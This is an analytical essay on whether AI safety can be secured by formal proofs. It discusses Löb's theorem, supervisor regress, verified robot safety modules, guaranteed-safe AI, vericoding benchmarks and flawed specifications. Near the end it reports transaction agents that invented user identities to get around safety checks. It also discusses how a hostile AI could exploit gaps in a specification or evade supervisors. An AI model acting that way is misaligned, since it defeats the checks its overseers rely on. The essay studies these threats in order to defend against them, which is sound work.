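Suppose an AI acts only after proving, in a proof system T, that the action is safe. It designs a faster successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor without checking each future action, the AI tries to prove in T that any action T proves safe really is safe. Löb's theorem says that if T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true", then T can already prove P. The AI can therefore vouch for the successor's proof about an action only if T can already prove that action safe, so it can't approve the successor's proofs in general.

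The case where P is "1 = 0" shows why. "If T proves that 1 = 0, then 1 = 0" means that T never proves that 1 = 0, and so that T contains no contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system capable of basic arithmetic can prove that it contains no contradiction.

The AI could use a stronger system to prove that T is reliable, but its successor would then be limited to T, and the next one to something weaker. This is a real difficulty for an AI that repeatedly replaces itself based on its own proofs, but it matters much less to a developer choosing a frozen network. People can accept T as reliable without proving it in T, as mathematicians do with their own axioms. Also, a direct proof that a program never outputs a certain command doesn't depend on trusting any proofs the program might produce.

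### Whether a safe and trusted system can match people

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (September 2025) uses similar self-reference to argue that safety limits ability. It counts a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know", and as trusted if people assume that it is safe. An AGI must have some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve. The paper's theorem is that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once.

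In the simplest version, the system, A, always gives an answer. As in the halting-problem proof, a program G queries A about whether G will eventually stop, then runs forever if A answers yes and stops otherwise. A "yes" would be false, so a safe system never gives it, and G therefore stops. Anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove in a few lines that G stops, but A can't give that answer without making it false. Training A to handle G doesn't help, because the improved system would fail on a new program that queries it. The result also holds for systems that only have to give roughly accurate probabilities.

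However, people win this contest only because G consults A and not them. A program that asked a particular person whether it would stop, and then did the opposite, would defeat that person in the same way. The definition of AGI is also very strict, because a system that fails on even one contrived program doesn't qualify. According to the paper that presents the theorem, such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A superintelligence that answered "don't know" about G would be just as useful.

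### Who checks the supervisor

Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervising one AGI with another leads to an endless regress. A supervisor weaker than the system can observe only part of the system's behaviour, so the system can misbehave elsewhere. A supervisor strong enough to avoid this problem is also an AGI and needs its own supervisor, so the one at the top is always unverified. He concludes that neither debate nor any similar method escapes this dilemma.

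His theorem assumes that every supervisor can carry out any computation and modifies itself in ways that can make it unsafe. His argument about weak supervisors assumes that they judge a system only by its behaviour on a limited set of inputs. Neither assumption holds for a proof checker, which never modifies itself and can confirm a proof about infinitely many inputs without observing the system's behaviour on any of them. It can also be much simpler than the system that wrote the proof.

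The regress is more worrying when supervision requires judgement. Developers might then build a chain in which each AI supervises a slightly stronger one. Elasky and colleagues note that when Engels and colleagues tested supervision in four games, debate was the most successful method, but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger. A developer can end the chain with a fixed program that people can inspect, but only for claims exact enough for that program to check.

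## Would it help to build systems that are easier to verify?

Building AI systems to be easier to verify would help with narrow, well-understood tasks, where a developer can prove limits on what a system does without having to determine whether it is hostile. It would not yet produce a general-purpose superintelligence with a proof of safety. However, AI models have recently made proofs about ordinary software much easier to produce. This makes it more practical to have a powerful network write software, prove that the software is correct, and deploy only the software. This approach remains difficult for the many useful tasks that have no exact specification.

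### Building from proven parts

Melo and colleagues propose building systems from a small library of models and operations that people have proven to have some property, rather than inspecting whatever networks training produces. Developers would combine these parts only in ways that preserve the property. Every combination then has the property too, so nobody has to check the finished system separately.

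Building systems that are easier to verify helps with some properties. For example, if every layer of a network always finishes running, so does the network. Melo and colleagues also describe a network that should output a probability but sometimes outputs a number above 1. Adding a final step that maps every number into the range from 0 to 1 guarantees a valid output.

Harmlessness is different, because harmless parts can make a harmful whole. A program that reads passwords and a program that sends emails may both be safe alone, but together they could send the passwords to a thief. Nobody has a list of operations that always produce a non-hostile program from non-hostile ones. Melo and colleagues also report no experiments.

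Another option is to replace the network with a program that people can read. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, used a small programming language called C-RASP, which researchers designed to express the kinds of pattern that transformers can learn. Its programs work mostly by counting. For example, one program checks whether the brackets in a text match:

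1. At each position, count the opening brackets and the closing brackets so far.
2. Record a violation if there are ever more closing brackets than opening ones.
3. At the end, accept the text if there were no violations and the two counts are equal.

Jiang and colleagues find such programs by making small random changes and mostly keeping those that classify more examples correctly. A separate tool then tries to prove that the program meets a specification for texts of every length. With a complete specification, they found a provably correct program for 15 of 18 simple patterns within five minutes. With examples and only a partial specification, they succeeded for 11. They did not find a program that checks whether a text contains an even number of a's, which C-RASP can't express.

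These programs are far simpler than a language model. Jiang and colleagues learned them directly from examples rather than extracting them from a trained transformer, so the method can't yet turn an existing network into a readable program. Even for C-RASP, some questions about which inputs a program accepts are undecidable in general, so readable code doesn't guarantee that we can answer them.

### A small verified module on a large network

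A developer may be able to keep the large network and verify only the part that chooses the actions. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) divides a robot's software into a large controller and a small safety module. The controller interprets images and instructions and condenses them into 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1. The safety module combines these with simple sensor readings, such as the distance to the nearest obstacles, and chooses the movement. The module has only two layers of 32 units, so existing verifiers can analyse it.

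A typical specification is that the robot must not drive forward when an obstacle is close ahead. This must hold for every set of numbers the controller could send, so it should not matter if the controller makes mistakes or is even hostile. The verifier finds regions of inputs where the module meets the specification. Outside these regions, a program called a shield checks each movement and replaces unsafe ones.

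| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Success without shield | Success with shield | Violations without shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving around a flat arena | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Indoor robot, custom controller | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf controller | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% |

With the shield, no simulated robot broke its specification. The shield reduced performance only slightly, except with the off-the-shelf controller, which completed 12 percentage points fewer tasks. A physical robot collided in 28% of runs without the shield and in none of 18 runs with it, though 18 runs are too few to rule out a collision rate of about 15%.

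The certificates are also statistical. Corsi and colleagues set the verifier so that, with 99.99% confidence, at most 0.5% of the certified region was unsafe. This may be good enough if the controller makes random mistakes, but a hostile one could search for numbers that lead to any unsafe part. An exact proof would remove this weakness, and may be feasible for such a small module.

The specification can also cover only what the simple sensors measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a rule against placing a glass near the edge of a table. The module can't enforce this rule because only the controller, which is unverified, can recognise a glass.

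### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to apply the same idea to AI in general. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a version in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), and Dalrymple and colleagues set out a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The framework has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world.
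- The specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct.

Suppose an AI system controls the gates of a dam. The world model would describe how rain and gate positions change the water level, and how likely each amount of rain is. The specification might be that the chance of a flood stays below 1 in a million per year. The verifier would have to prove that the controller meets this specification, including in storms that no test had covered.

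If the controller could affect the world only through the gates, the developer wouldn't need to know whether it was hostile, because the proof would limit the damage it could do. Tegmark and Omohundro also propose hardware that won't run any program without a valid proof, so that nobody could skip the check.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) committed £59 million to this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The original plan was to develop mathematical tools, train specialised AI to use them, and test the results in areas such as electricity grids. In late 2025, ARIA dropped a large planned investment in the specialised AI because general-purpose models were improving so quickly. It shifted its effort towards the tools.

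### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as those symbols model it accurately. He argues that the most feared threats from AI involve human bodies, minds and societies, which nobody can model precisely enough. Even a good model needs accurate measurements of the starting conditions. A proof about a machine's design also doesn't show that a particular machine still matches that design, so people would have to keep inspecting it.

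Supporters reply that a model can be useful without being exact. An engineer can show that a bridge will hold without simulating every atom, by assuming weaker steel and heavier traffic than anyone expects. A world model can similarly allow for a range of possible outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring events and switching to a simpler backup system if events fall outside that range.

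Experience with computer hardware supports both sides. A processor should be unusually easy to model, because engineers design it to follow a written standard. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified an operating system's kernel (the core program that controls the rest of the computer). They used the official model of one processor family and their own models of memory and devices. In 77 tests comparing the combined model with three reference machines, including a software emulator, they found 35 discrepancies.

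Most of the discrepancies did not affect the proof. A more serious one was that the model's disk always handled requests in order, while the emulator's disk could reorder them. The researchers also found an error in the official processor model. They were able to correct both errors and repair the proof, which supports the view that careful modelling can work. But a dam, a hospital or an economy has no official model to start from, and testing every important part of it would be much harder.

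The supporters' reply is convincing for a bridge or a dam, but less so for a superintelligence that talks to people. Nobody has a model of which messages could persuade a person to do something dangerous. Anyone building a cautious model would have to assume that almost any message could, and then no useful system would pass verification.

Yudkowsky and Soares neither expect nor demand a proof of safety. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he was not asking for "provable" alignment and would accept an AI capable of some decisive feat of engineering if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. They argue that developers can't meet even this standard with networks nobody understands. Rejecting guaranteed-safe AI as unrealistic therefore doesn't answer their argument.

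### Running the code instead of the network

In his November 2025 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes a way to avoid verifying the network. Powerful networks would discover knowledge and algorithms, then write what they found as formally verified software, and people would rely only on that software. He compares the network to a researcher who invents a way to fly a rocket to a space station. People would ask the researcher for a program and check it, rather than have the researcher steer the rocket.

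In the method Tegmark calls vericoding, a person writes the specification, an AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker confirms the proof. Tegmark says the checker needs only about 300 lines of Python.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on thousands of specifications in three languages. The models did best in Dafny, where automatic tools fill in many proof steps, and worst in Lean, where the writer has to supply more of them. Newer results are in the lower half of the table.

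| Task | Published | What the AI had to write | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications in Dafny | September 2025 | Program and proof | 82% |
| Specifications in Verus, a tool for Rust programs | September 2025 | Program and proof | 44% |
| Specifications in Lean | September 2025 | Program and proof | 27% |
| Contest problems in Rust, one attempt | May 2026 | Proof only | 14% |
| Contest problems in Rust, up to 40 official checks per theorem | October 2026 | Proof only | 100% |
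| Whole software projects in Lean | August 2026 | Programs and proofs | 27 of 43 projects |

Tegmark also reports that success at the easier task of verifying existing Dafny programs rose from 68% to 96% in a year. However, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that 96% is the share of problems solved by at least one of several models. The best single model solved about 89%.

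The contest problems come from *VeriContest* (2026), which has about 1,000 problems with expert-reviewed specifications. At first, the best model, GPT-5.5, could prove only about 14% of the programs correct. Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs for every problem. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each.

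The two results aren't directly comparable, because Serbanuta and colleagues tested their own tool, translated the problems into Lean, and let the model revise a failed proof. But these changes don't seem to explain all of the improvement. The team also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, and it failed on one.

Larger projects are harder to verify because a change to one program can invalidate proofs elsewhere. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write and verify 43 projects, in areas such as cryptography and distributed systems. Ten of the projects were too hard for every agent they tested. The agents often tried to prove each specification separately, when they needed general results they could reuse across the project.

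### What a software proof costs

Proofs used to be expensive, as the seL4 kernel shows. *Paper Notes* (Lin, 2026) puts the original effort specific to seL4 at about 11 person-years. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) estimated that verifying the kernel cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering. This was still cheaper than traditional certification of highly critical software.

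Kaashoek and Zeldovich had AI agents write the proof for their kernel, xv6, which is small and used mainly for teaching.

| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Program | About 9,300 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof | About 200,000 lines | About 1.3 million lines written by AI, plus generated files |
| Human effort | About 11 person-years | Two researchers over 102 days |
| Assumed correct at first | Compiler, some low-level code and hardware | Hardware model, but not the compiler |

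Even if both researchers had worked every day, their effort would come to about 0.6 person-years, roughly a twentieth of the figure for seL4. The comparison is rough because the kernels and theorems differ. They paid less than $3,000 for AI subscriptions, plus computer rental. The agents needed a lot of guidance, and the researchers wrote them 6,058 prompts, some of which laid out the main ideas of the proof.

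The proof uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, including several that could crash it. Each time the researchers changed the kernel, an agent repaired the proof, typically in about 35 minutes. Such quick repairs would help with systems that change often, since a certificate for one version doesn't automatically cover the next.

None of this makes a trained network easier to verify. Programmers had divided xv6 into functions with known purposes, so the agents could prove facts about one function at a time. The weights of a large network have no such divisions. Easier software proofs therefore strengthen the case for having a network write programs, but do little to help a developer verify the network itself.

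A verified kernel could also help contain an untrusted system. Klein and colleagues describe a Boeing helicopter that ran ordinary Linux software and critical flight software on one computer, with the seL4 kernel keeping them apart. Professional attackers received full control of the Linux part but couldn't break out or disrupt the rest. However, the seL4 proof doesn't cover information that leaks through the timing of operations. A kernel also can't stop a system from misleading people through messages it is allowed to send.

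### Errors in the specification

A correct proof of the wrong specification can be worse than no proof, because people may trust the result. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Bursuc and colleagues found a few specifications in their own collection that had such trivial solutions. An honest AI might find one of these gaps by accident, and a hostile AI could search for them.

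AI models often make mistakes when they translate ordinary language into formal specifications. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, highlights one test of translation into a language for describing planning problems. GPT-4o's translations followed the language's rules 96% of the time, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time.

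Newer models do better than GPT-4o. On the contest problems, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification that passed the tests 57% of the time. But if a system had ten requirements and each translation had an independent 57% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 0.4% of the time.

A finished program can also have a valid proof and still be incorrect. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) examined verified code that AI agents wrote in Lean for 161 problems. The proof checker certified about 90% of one agent's solutions, but only about a third passed an audit of the whole process, including the specification.

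People can review specifications, which are usually much shorter than proofs. One of the main theorems about xv6 covers what the screen may show when someone types certain commands. Its statement depends on 4,627 lines of definitions, not counting the official processor model, while the proof runs to 1.3 million lines. But those definitions are not much shorter than the kernel itself. A specification for a system that ran a company would be longer and much harder to write.

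### What would be lost

If developers ran only software proven to meet its specification, they would still get a lot from a superintelligence. It could produce mathematical proofs, secure operating systems, faster algorithms and controllers for well-understood machines. A person can specify what each of these should do without knowing how to build it.

Other tasks, such as making a wise medical diagnosis or writing a good business plan, have no exact specification, so nobody can prove that a program does them well. A developer could verify some properties of such a program, for example that it never prescribes more than a fixed dose, but its judgement would still come from unverified components. Corsi and colleagues made the same compromise when they left the robot's understanding of images and language in the unverified controller.

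Tegmark expects this loss to shrink. Cats can't put any of their knowledge into code, while people can put a modest fraction of theirs into code. He conjectures that this fraction keeps growing with intelligence. This may be right for knowledge that consists of hidden rules. But if a skill depends on millions of small associations, a program that captured it might be as hard to check as the original network. More intelligence also wouldn't give people an exact specification for a task whose goal they can't define.

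Safety restrictions don't always make a system less useful. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carried out transactions for customers. Even when a filter stopped as many as 94% of their unsafe actions, the agents usually finished fewer than one task in 20 without an error or a safety violation, partly because they invented user identities to get around the checks. With another method, which steered the model to a permitted action while it was writing, GPT-5's compliance with the rules rose from 84% to 100%, and its usefulness rose slightly. These are single studies in narrow settings, but they suggest that a restriction's effect on usefulness depends on whether the system can find a permitted way to do its task.

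Tegmark's plan also requires running the network, because the network writes the code. A developer would have to keep a possibly hostile superintelligence sealed off while it worked, and let out only programs with valid proofs. This would be much safer than giving it access to the internet or letting it talk freely with people. But the developer would have to rely on the seal before any proven software existed, and competitors who used their networks directly would have fewer limits on what they could sell.
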